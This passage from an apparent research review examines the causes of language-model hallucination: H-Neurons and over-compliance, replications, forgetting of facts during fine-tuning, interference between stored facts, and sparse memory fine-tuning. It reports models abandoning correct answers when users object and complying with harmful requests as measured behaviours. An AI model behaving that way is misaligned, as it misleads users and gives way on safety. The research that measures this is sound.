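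They tested the classifiers on new replies, half of them false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy and, in brackets, the accuracy of classifiers trained on the same number of random neurons. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column covers questions about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Invented things |
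|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78% (62%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81% (61%) | 70% (53%) | 87% (57%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77% (62%) | 71% (56%) | 72% (57%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84% (65%) | 72% (62%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% (56%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% (68%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

The selected neurons clearly beat random ones on both sets of real questions, even though the classifiers had seen no biomedical questions in training. The results for invented things are less consistent. Llama-3.1-8B's classifier did worse than chance, which contradicts the researchers' statement that the selected neurons did better for every model in every setting. The high scores in this column are hard to interpret. Any confident answer about an invented medicine is false, so the acceptable replies presumably decline or express doubt. A classifier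 might distinguish these replies from confident answers without detecting falsehood, which could explain why even random neurons reached 81% for Mistral-7B.

The training examples do not show whether H-Neurons are related to the decision to answer. Gao and colleagues excluded questions that a model declined to answer, so the classifier learned only to distinguish false answers from correct ones.

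### Over-compliance

To test what H-Neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was generating its reply. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them unchanged, and 3 triples their activations. The researchers then measured four kinds of behaviour:

- accepting a false premise, such as a question about the feathers of cats
- following false information in the prompt
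- abandoning a correct answer after the user questions it
- complying with a harmful request

All four generally became more common as the factor increased. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points, the rates rose by about 9 and 7 points as the factor went from 0 to 3. The increase was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, amplifying the neurons made the model first more likely and then less likely to abandon correct answers.

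Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response would be false or unsafe. On this view, a model invents a date when asked for one for the same reason that it abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Rewards for guessing could strengthen this tendency, but it could also have other sources.

None of the four tests measures how often a model states false facts from memory, although the questions with false premises come close. Following information in the prompt isn't always a fault, since retrieval systems depend on it. More importantly, Gao and colleagues do not report scaling an equal number of random neurons for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to H-Neurons.

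They also tested whether the neurons already play this role before post-training. They applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the corresponding base models and measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. The classifiers scored above chance (0.5) for all six models on all three sets of real questions, and above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. Post-training also tended to change H-Neurons less than other neurons.

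This is compatible with the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since post-training may add a tendency to decline without removing the base model's tendency to continue any text. However, the transfer shows only that the same neurons help to predict false answers in base models, not that they cause over-compliance there.

### Attempts to replicate the result

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and its medical counterpart, MedGemma 4B. The neurons again predicted false answers. For Gemma, AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA with nine neurons, 0.97 on BioASQ with eight, and only 0.63 on NQ-Open, a set of general web questions, with four. Cavus and colleagues describe these results as stronger than the original ones, but the two studies use different measures. Cavus and colleagues measure how far AUROC exceeds 0.5, whereas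 the original figures are gains in accuracy over random neurons.

The identity of the neurons was much less certain. Across the three datasets, the classifiers for Gemma selected 22 neurons, and 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When two neurons are strongly correlated, the penalty in the classifier tends to leave only one with a nonzero weight, and small differences in the training data can determine which. The selected neurons may therefore be arbitrary members of larger correlated groups.

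Further checks supported this interpretation. Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled training data and divided the number of neurons that two selections shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the dataset. Two sets of ten neurons with seven in common would score 0.54. When the researchers switched to a penalty that spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons ranked near the top. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce, but no neuron was selected for all three datasets.

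Even so, the classifier trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.87 on BioASQ. Different sets of neurons can evidently carry much the same signal, so a classifier can work on new questions even if the neurons it uses have no special role.

Cavus and colleagues also switched off the selected neurons. On TriviaQA, Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, a loss of about 12 questions out of 500. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a loss of about seven. Their significance test compares the model with and without the selected neurons, but not the selected neurons with the random ones, so it does not establish their claim that the effect goes beyond the random baseline. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%.

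Cavus and colleagues scored refusals as incorrect, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model hallucinated more. If H-Neurons make a model more likely to answer, switching them off should turn some answers, including correct ones, into refusals. If the neurons instead help the model recall facts, switching them off should produce more wrong answers. Accuracy would fall in both cases, but separate counts of wrong answers and refusals would distinguish them. The two groups also set the strength of the classifier's penalty differently. Gao and colleagues chose it partly to preserve performance on TriviaQA when they switched the neurons off, while Cavus and colleagues used a fixed strength.

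*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six kinds of task. Classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on the task they were trained for, but only 0.56 on other tasks. The original tests, which showed successful transfer from trivia to biomedicine, all asked for facts, while the new tasks included moral judgments, the sentiment of financial news and the detection of security flaws in code. A wrong answer to one of these is not necessarily a hallucination, so the results mainly show that H-Neurons are not general detectors of error.

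Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the neurons' activations in three of the models, using 200 new questions from each domain. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate on the task used to select them by 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by less than 0.1 points. Neither change was statistically significant.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, reached a similar result with four models and four sets of medical questions. Changing the selected neurons altered the models' output slightly more than changing random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, either overall or in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some combinations included too few false answers for a reliable test. Stronger changes did not improve accuracy either.

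Their detection results help explain why random neurons did badly in the original study. The selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50. With about 300 neurons from a single layer, random sets predicted false answers just as well. For Llama-3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues had compared roughly nine selected neurons with the same number of random ones. A few well-chosen neurons can therefore beat a few random ones even if the signal is spread across much of the layer.

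Some of this signal may only reflect which dataset a question came from. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four datasets with very different error rates. One of their models, Meditron-7B, was wrong on 74% of the questions in one medical exam dataset but on only 5% of a set of automatically generated questions. Based on the published error rates, knowing only the source dataset would be enough to reach an AUROC of about 0.77 for Meditron-7B, and the actual detector reached 0.80. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures are 0.67 and 0.86, so its detector must have used considerably more than the source of the question.

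These failures to reduce errors do not rule out a link between H-Neurons and the decision to answer. Many of the questions in both studies had a fixed set of answers, as in a multiple-choice exam, so they couldn't test whether the model would otherwise have declined. A better test would use open questions, allow the model to decline, and count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately. For now, there is good evidence that H-Neurons help to predict false answers but no reliable evidence that suppressing them reduces hallucination.

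### Shared neurons with a consistent effect

If the original scaling results are right, H-Neurons are shared across several behaviours, including answers to false premises, responses to objections and compliance with harmful requests. But the reported effect doesn't match the interference account, under which random leaks between unrelated features should make a model accept more false premises in some cases and fewer in others. Gao and colleagues instead found that amplifying the neurons generally increased compliance on all four tests.

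General damage to the model could also explain the increase in compliance. Rejecting a false premise or a harmful request may depend on fragile behaviour added in post-training, which tripling the activations of almost any group of neurons might disrupt. But damage from switching neurons off should then increase compliance too, and Gao and colleagues report that switching them off reduced it. This result favours a systematic effect, although a comparison with random neurons is still needed to confirm it.

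A neuron can contribute to many tasks without being polysemantic. For example, a neuron that represents a general tendency to comply may respond to the same feature in all of them. By contrast, the neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found to respond to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" is polysemantic, because those phrases are unrelated. The signal being spread across many neurons doesn't imply interference either. Many neurons can contribute to one direction, and later layers can add up their contributions while keeping that direction distinct from others.

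Interference is more plausible in the recognition features. An invented name might overlap with a famous one and partly activate the features for a known person, which would then suppress the tendency to decline. The response to "Michael Joordan" suggests that Gemma can detect a small change to a familiar name, but one example is weak evidence of how reliably it does so. Researchers could test this directly by asking models about invented names that are increasingly similar to famous ones and measuring both the recognition features and the rate of false answers. Such overlap is not needed to explain the Karpathy case, because the model correctly recognised his name but did not know of a paper by him.

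Random noise in the recognition features should also make a model answer some questions about unknown subjects and decline some about known ones. A model that rarely declines, such as GPT-5.5 on *AA-Omniscience*, is more likely to have a low threshold for answering. Training could set that threshold without any interference.

The decision to answer also does not determine which false answer the model gives. When Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to decline the question about Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper from his field. Overlap between stored facts could influence the choice of title even if it did not affect the decision to answer.

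## Whether overlap between stored facts causes errors

Facts stored in a matrix with random keys interfere with each other, but a trained language model might arrange its facts so that they don't. Researchers can test this by teaching a model new facts and counting how many old ones it then gets wrong.

### Old answers lost to new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the base model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

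The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all. A model trained only on unknown facts then gave the right answer to 56% of the test questions it had originally known best, compared with 96% at the earlier stopping point. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula predicted accuracy fairly well:

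accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer during training, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts.

The new facts may have overwritten old ones, as in the interference account, or the model may have learned to give answers it has no basis for, as in behaviour cloning. Gekhman and colleagues favoured the second explanation because the harm extended to seven kinds of question that did not appear in training. For example, learning where places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. But the effect on these questions was less than half as large as on the kinds that did appear in training, with a coefficient of −3.0 compared with −8.3.

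They also replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the questions in the training set were unknown, this stopped the decline in accuracy. The model stayed at 62% on the questions it chose to answer, while a model trained without the replacement fell from 43% to 39%. By the end of training, the model with the replaced answers got about 34% of all questions right and 21% wrong, compared with 39% and 61% for the other model. Behaviour cloning predicts this improvement, but so does overwriting, because the replacement also removed the new facts that could have overwritten the old ones.

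### Invented places with ordinary and random names

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate behaviour cloning, limited memory and overlap. They define hallucination narrowly as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

They first reproduced the earlier result by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown ones. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

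In the main experiment, the researchers taught the model which country each of many invented places was in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions had the same wording in both cases, and a program assigned each place a real country at random. The number of places ranged from 1,000 to a million.

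The model learned every new fact in both conditions. After a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points from a peak of about 98%. With random identifiers, the loss was 0 to 4 points at every scale. Replacing the countries in the answers with invented names or random labels made little difference. After a million facts, the loss was still 38 to 41 points with name-like places and about 4 with random identifiers.

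Limited memory can't explain this difference. Storing one of 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million answers take fewer than 8 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model of this size could hold about 3 billion bits. There were also as many answers to store for the random identifiers as for the name-like places.

The result is also some evidence against behaviour cloning, because both conditions trained the model to name a country for an unfamiliar place. But a model can learn a habit that applies only to certain inputs. It might name an arbitrary country for anything that resembles a place name, but treat strings beginning with "Loc_" separately. The wrong answers could help to settle this. If the model gives Milan the country of similar invented places, interference is the more likely cause, while arbitrary guesses would suggest behaviour cloning. Kaplan and colleagues report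 how many facts the model lost, but not which countries it named instead.

### Degrees of overlap

To vary the overlap more gradually, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two tokens of each name-like place with tokens from random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the invented places and those for real cities. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

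| Names of the new places | Average similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises with each increase in similarity. This is the best evidence so far that overlap causes wrong answers, because the network, the number of facts and the training procedure stayed the same, and the network had far more memory than it needed.

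The experiment doesn't show which kind of overlap matters. The name-like places share tokens with real places, and each replacement removes some of those tokens and also makes the internal vectors less similar. Training on "Bergadena" may cause errors by changing how the network processes the token "Berg", which also begins "Bergamo". To separate the two effects, researchers would need new places whose names share no tokens with real ones but whose internal vectors are similar. If shared tokens were the cause, the errors would still count as interference, but superposition would not be needed to explain them.

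Assigning countries at random also makes overlap more harmful than it would normally be. A real town with an Italian-sounding name is probably in Italy, and in the matrix store, a neighbour with the same answer makes recall more reliable. In this experiment, the program assigned nearly every Italian-sounding place to some other country, so neighbours almost always had conflicting answers. The experiment also could not have detected any benefit from overlap, because it tested only facts that the model already answered reliably.

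### A law of forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with the same kind of associative memory that Nichani and colleagues analysed, in which the matrix W maps a key k to a score for each answer vector u. One training step on a new fact, with key k_j and answer vector u_a, changes the matrix by

ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_jᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of all answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The step raises the correct answer's score for the new key and lowers the others. For an old fact with key k_h, the score of any answer y changes by

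η × (u_y · (u_a − ū)) × (k_j · k_h)

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena's key and Milan's. The same step for a place whose key is at right angles to Milan's does not change the scores for Milan.

With many new facts, some of these changes favour the correct answer and others work against it, so they partly cancel. Their combined effect behaves like random noise, and the probability of losing an old fact is approximately

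P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

S = M × average squared overlap

Here M is the number of new facts and d is the dimension of the vectors. The margin m is the correct answer's lead over the closest competing answer before fine-tuning, and g is a decreasing function that the theory doesn't specify. The noise doubles with four times as many new facts or twice the overlap, and halves with four times the dimension.

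Some other results agree with the law. Accuracy fell by about 13 points on well-known facts and by about 21 points on facts that the model had recalled under only some prompts. The latter presumably had smaller margins. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended 18 points below. Larger models have wider vectors, but they probably also have larger margins, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of dimension by itself.

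The measured similarities fit the law less well. Random identifiers had an average cosine of 0.45 with real cities, so their average squared overlap is at least 0.2. S is therefore at least 200,000 for a million identifiers, but at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places, because no cosine is greater than 1. By the law, the identifiers should cause far more forgetting than the names, yet they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names.

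The law could still hold if the vectors for all these strings share a large component that does little damage. The relevant overlap for random identifiers could then be close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the law predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much. They also list simplifying assumptions that their experiments violate, such as that every new fact has a different answer. The law is best read as an explanation of why overlap matters, since the raw similarities don't predict the effect of overlap at different scales.

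### Moving representations and protecting old answers

The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, but in the real model they moved. Kaplan and colleagues tracked the vectors for real places at a middle layer while the model learned 10,000 invented ones. Within the first pass through the data, the cosine between the old and new versions of each vector fell from 1 to about 0.95, whether the invented places had names or random identifiers. It then stayed there when they had identifiers but fell to about 0.89 when they had names. The vectors for real places also moved relative to each other and, on average, away from those for the invented places. Learning similar places therefore changes both the keys for old facts and what those keys retrieve, but the law describes only the change in what they retrieve.

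The researchers used self-distillation to protect the old facts. They trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. During the rest of training, they penalised the model whenever its output probabilities differed from those of the copy on the same text. They compared this with penalising changes to the weights and with training only some of the weights. The table shows results for the original 8,000 unknown facts.

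| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 95% | 78% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| Penalty on weight changes | 95% | 81% |
| LoRA adapter, rank 64 | 95% | 83% |
| Self-distillation | 93% | 91% |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. Self-distillation is more informative because the model learned nearly as many new facts as with standard training. With the name-like places, self-distillation also kept the vectors for real places at a cosine similarity of about 0.95, the same as with random identifiers, while the penalty on weight changes left the loss at about 10 points.

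According to the law, a weight penalty does little because it limits changes in every direction equally, while only changes that affect the scores of competing answers do harm. Another comparison supports this: when the distillation penalty covered only the saved copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position, the loss was still only about 3 points, compared with about 10 for 76 random tokens. Self-distillation doesn't prove that interference caused the original errors, though. If fine-tuning had taught the model to guess, keeping its output probabilities close to their earlier values would probably have limited the guessing too.

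The effect was smaller in ordinary instruction tuning. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, and tested it on 229 facts it had known well. Under standard training, accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak but 2.6 points, or about six questions, below the original model's. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above the original model's. Fine-tuning for a few passes on mixed data should therefore cause much less damage than a million conflicting place names did.

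### Lost facts and hidden ones

A model may still have a fact stored even if it answers wrongly after fine-tuning. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that much of the lost accuracy can be recovered. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about invented people, such as their university and year of birth, and then fine-tuned it on questions about other people, some of whom it had never seen. When every question of one kind was about unknown people, the model's accuracy on the same kind of question about known people fell by more than half.

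When the fine-tuned model began its answer, it also gave less attention to the tokens of the person's name and more to the rest of the question. Adding a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original values reduced the loss of accuracy. So did ending the training with questions about known people. When these made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known people. The same data in random order worked less well. The final questions also improved recall for kinds of fact they did not cover, so they can't simply have retaught the model the lost answers.

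This suggests a different cause from overlap between subjects. To see how the damage spreads, Dang and colleagues trained the model on unknown people in one task and tested it on variants of that task. The model lost 17 points on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, and 7 points on variants with different wording but the same meaning. In their experiments, the harm depended on the words around the name, while in the experiment with invented places it depended on the name itself.

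Neither cause accounts for all the results. The questions about Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee had identical wording, so wording alone can't explain why one did so much more damage. Updating only the feed-forward layers also produced the full loss on real facts. The attention weights stayed fixed in that experiment, though attention patterns could still have changed because the inputs to the attention layers did. But if new facts had simply overwritten old ones, a few questions about other people should not have brought the old ones back.

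*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) studies small transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts. In one setting, recall of old facts collapsed during fine-tuning on new ones and then returned, although no old fact appeared in the training data, so the old facts must have survived the collapse. According to the paper, fine-tuning had moved all their representations in a common direction, and removing that shift eliminated the collapse. When only the location of the new answers was changed, the same fine-tuning produced a slow, steady decline instead. Interference can therefore hide a fact temporarily as well as weaken it, and a single accuracy figure after fine-tuning doesn't distinguish the two.

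### Errors in a network that is too small

All these experiments add facts to a network that already holds others. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) instead trained a one-layer transformer on all its facts together and examined its errors when its vectors were too short to hold all the facts.

Researchers gave each of 4,096 subjects one fact for each of 16 relations, such as "mother of" or "employer of". A program drew every answer at random from the same pool of 4,096. In the matrix store, the keys are random and the weights hold the facts. In this experiment, training could adjust the subjects' input vectors, and each vector came to hold a combination of all 16 answers for its subject. The feed-forward layer learned to pick out the answer for the relation in the question. When the researchers wrote a new set of facts into the subject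 vectors, the same layer could retrieve many of them without retraining.

The network recalled every fact when it had 128 dimensions. With fewer, the 16 answers had to share dimensions, and Ravfogel and colleagues predicted that the network would confuse them. They also predicted two rarer errors: giving the answer for a subject with a similar vector, and giving an answer whose vector resembles the correct answer's. As a control, they trained networks whose input vectors stayed fixed at random values.

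| Input vectors | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors: right subject, wrong relation | Errors: similar subject | Errors: similar answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Trained | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Trained | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Fixed | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Fixed | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

In the trained-vector networks, 84% to 89% of the errors were of a predicted type, and nearly all of those were other facts about the right subject. Only 0.4% of randomly chosen wrong answers would be. With 48 dimensions, the network gave the correct answer an average probability of 36% and the subject's 15 other answers a combined 34%. When the network was wrong, the correct answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

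These errors involve limited memory as well as interference. The facts amount to about 690,000 bits, and the network with 48 dimensions has a little over 410,000 parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it has only slightly more memory than it needs, and the networks with 24 and 32 dimensions have too little. In those two, the shortage makes errors unavoidable, and the overlap between answers determines which errors they make.

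The control is arguably better evidence for interference. With 256 dimensions, it has about 1.6 million trainable weights, so even at 1 bit per weight it could store the facts twice over. It still got 45% of the questions wrong, probably because its input vectors were random and overlapped. Most of its errors fit none of the predicted types. So interference among random vectors can produce wrong answers that look arbitrary, and researchers who count only confusions between similar facts may underestimate interference.

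Ravfogel and colleagues compare their networks' errors to a language model confusing one capital city with another. But that mistake involves the right relation and the wrong subject, which was the rare type of error in their experiment. The common type, with the right subject and the wrong relation, depends on all relations sharing the same possible answers. A language model asked for Marie Curie's birthplace can rule out "physicist" because it isn't a place. Interference between facts about one subject is more plausible when the answers are of the same kind, such as a person's places of birth and death.

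There is some evidence that large models also store a subject's facts together. In five pretrained models, researchers could apply a linear formula to the internal vector for a person's name and recover facts such as occupation or country of birth with accuracy well above chance. They did not test whether these facts interfere with each other.

### Popular facts and rare ones

Overlap should do more damage when one of two similar facts is much more common in the training text. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines questions with several conditions, where the model seems to ignore one. Suppose the training text mentions Milan in Italy 1,000 times and Milan in Ohio once. A model asked for the country of Milan, Ohio, might answer "Italy" because the word "Milan" outweighs "Ohio". This can happen even when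 the training text is entirely true, because the model combines parts of different facts.

Such errors became more frequent as the ratio of common to rare conditions rose, and as the description of the common condition got longer. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as over-generalisation, in which the model applies a frequent pattern where it doesn't hold. The matrix store can make the same kind of error when training gives one of two similar facts much more weight than the other.

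But popularity matters even without interference. A model that never learned the rare fact should still guess the common answer, since that is usually right. To show that overlap is to blame, researchers need cases in which the model has stored the rare fact but gives the common answer. Zhang and colleagues reduced hallucinations by 11% to 39%, depending on the model and dataset, by changing only how the model selects its output, without further training. Since this method adds no facts to the model, at least some of the correct answers were probably already available.

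*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) addresses such cases more directly, looking at models that correctly answer separate questions about the parts of a problem but name the wrong entity when a longer prompt combines them. Rarity alone doesn't explain these errors, because the model can recall the parts. The paper focuses instead on how strongly the keywords in the prompt are associated with each competing entity. This fits the interference account well, although an unusually strong association could also reflect a real regularity in the training text that doesn't apply in that case.

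### Keeping facts in separate places

If overlap causes errors, storing new facts in separate weights should protect the old ones. Sparse memory fine-tuning tries to do this with memory layers, which contain a large table. Each row has a key and a value, and for any token the network reads only the few rows whose keys match best. Fine-tuning then updates only the rows used most heavily for the new material.

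*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that, on factual questions, its method causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning or LoRA for the same amount of learning. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added sparse memory layers to pretrained models and also found little forgetting. In its experiments, full fine-tuning taught the models less and severely damaged their mathematical reasoning.

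Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller replication in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They used sparse memory fine-tuning to train a model with half a billion parameters on medical exam questions. Its accuracy on them rose by 2.5 points, while its accuracy on general trivia stayed within about 1 point of the original. LoRA and full fine-tuning produced larger gains on the medical questions but also more forgetting. A model that learns less usually forgets less, so this comparison doesn't show that separation itself protected the old facts.

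The results support separate storage as a way to preserve old answers, but they are weaker evidence about hallucination. A refusal lowers trivia accuracy as much as a false answer does, and sparse updates also change the network less overall. A more decisive experiment would update the same number of rows in two models, choosing rows that overlap heavily with old facts in one model and hardly at all in the other. If both models learned the same new facts, any difference in false answers about old ones would be due to the overlap.

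### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The most direct evidence comes from fine-tuning, but language models learn most of their facts in pretraining. During fine-tuning on invented places, the model may never see Milan again, so if the link between Milan and Italy weakens, nothing restores it. Pretraining mixes old and new facts, so if learning about another city weakens that link, the next passage about Milan can strengthen it again. An obscure village might appear only once or twice, so its facts are more vulnerable, but the model is also more likely never to have learned them properly.

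*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) pretrained language models from scratch on artificial facts, varied how often the facts appeared, and found that frequent facts tended to displace rare ones. Testing the interference account would instead require varying how much the facts overlap while keeping their frequencies equal. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained models from scratch, but they varied the size of the vectors and whether training could change them.

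The missing experiment would pretrain two otherwise identical networks on the same number of equally common facts, with subjects that overlap strongly in one network and weakly in the other. It should include several kinds of fact, because Kaplan and colleagues tested the effect of overlap only on the countries of places and only in their smallest model. The networks should also be allowed to decline to answer. In the fine-tuning experiments, every training example had an answer, so the training did little to encourage a model to decline when it had lost a fact.

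Such an experiment should include questions about subjects that never appeared in training. Made-up answers about invented towns and medicines are among the clearest cases of hallucination in ordinary use, but a definition based on forgetting excludes them because the model never had a correct answer to lose. Interference might lead a model to place an invented town in the same country as a similar real one. The experiments with invented places tested the reverse, whether learning about invented towns changes the answers about real ones.

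## Whether sharing in trained models behaves like noise

If shared neurons cause hallucinations through accidental leaks, the leaks should behave like noise. In the toy networks of Olah and colleagues, unwanted connections resembled noise in two ways. Removing one never made the network worse, and the connections were unrelated across networks that started from different random seeds. Studies of trained language models provide evidence on both points. Some switch off neurons that several tasks or languages use, and others compare the side effects of overlap across models.

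### Neurons that several tasks use

Counting shared neurons requires a rule for which neurons a task uses. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, scored every feed-forward neuron by how much a task's loss would change if the neuron's activation dropped to zero. They approximated this change as

score = |a × ∂L/∂a|

where a is the neuron's activation and ∂L/∂a is how fast the loss L changes with it. The 10% of neurons with the highest scores count as the task's neurons, and a neuron on the lists of two tasks counts as shared.

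This rule produces a list for every task, whether or not the neurons on it do anything special, so Leng and Xiong tested the lists by switching the neurons off. In Llama-2-7b, an open model, this lowered average accuracy on six classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, from 88% to 76%. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 85%. Switching off one task's neurons did less damage to the other tasks than to that task, so the neurons that matter most for a task are at least partly specific to it.

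Tasks of the same kind shared more neurons. Leng and Xiong combined the neuron lists for three training tasks, did the same for three test tasks, and divided the number of neurons on both combined lists by the number on at least one. The result was 21% to 22% when all six tasks involved classification or all six involved writing text, and 12% to 13% when the training and test tasks were of different kinds. Six random lists of the same length would give about 16%, so chance could account for much of the overlap.

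They then tested whether overlap helps a model apply its training to new tasks. They always fine-tuned 10% of the neurons on three classification tasks, but varied how many of those neurons were on the lists of three other classification tasks. As that share rose from 10% to 100%, accuracy on the other tasks rose from 80.2% to 82.2%. Accuracy on them averaged about 52% before any fine-tuning, so nearly all the improvement was already present at 10% overlap. The trained neurons also did not have to matter for the training tasks, so the experiment shows that training neurons the new tasks use helps slightly, but not that training neurons both sets of tasks use helps.

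Sharing also had a drawback. When Leng and Xiong fine-tuned the model on three tasks at once, accuracy peaked with 70% of the neurons trainable for classification and 50% for writing, then fell as more became trainable. When they fine-tuned it on one task at a time, accuracy kept rising. They attribute the difference to interference between the tasks.

The drop in performance was much larger when the tasks were trained one after another. After four tasks in sequence, a model whose weights were all trainable averaged 47% across them. Updating only the current task's neurons raised this to 71%, close to the 77% of separately trained models. This fits the version of the interference account in which later training overwrites earlier knowledge, although a wrong topic label for a news article is not a hallucination in the usual sense. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation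 in LLM Post-training* (2026) attributes the loss of abilities in fine-tuning more generally to interference between features, but its theory depends on the hypothesis that a layer's weights can be split without loss into one part per feature.

Unrelated tasks seem to share few of their most important neurons in larger models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 46 tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, physics and social understanding) in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The overlap in these neurons was 11% to 14% between tasks in the same domain but only 2% to 4% between tasks in different domains. Switching neurons off also had a larger effect within a domain than across domains, about 8.5 times as large in the largest model.

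Some neurons are influential on almost every task, though how many depends on the model. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) counts a neuron as shared only if it is among the 0.5% most influential on all seven tasks tested. In two of Google's Gemma models, at least 5% of these top neurons overlapped across tasks, compared with the 0.5% expected for two unrelated lists of neurons. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the list for one task barely overlapped with the lists for the others.

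These results count against the most literal version of the hypothesis, that neurons shared by unrelated tasks corrupt the outputs of those tasks. They are weaker evidence about superposition, because interference could come from small effects across thousands of neurons, none of which would rank among the most influential for either task.

### Neurons that several languages use

Sharing can also be defined by whether the same neuron is active for the same content in different languages. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave BLOOMZ-7B, an open multilingual model, each question in ten languages and recorded which neurons had a positive activation on the last token. They called a neuron all-shared if it was active in every language, partial-shared if active in several, specific if active in one, and non-activated if active in none.

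They then switched off each group of neurons. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two tasks in three of the languages. In the first task, the model must decide whether a statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the second, it is given an altered fact in English, then a question about that fact in the language shown.

| Neurons switched off | Inference: English | German | Russian | Altered fact: English | German | Russian |
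|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
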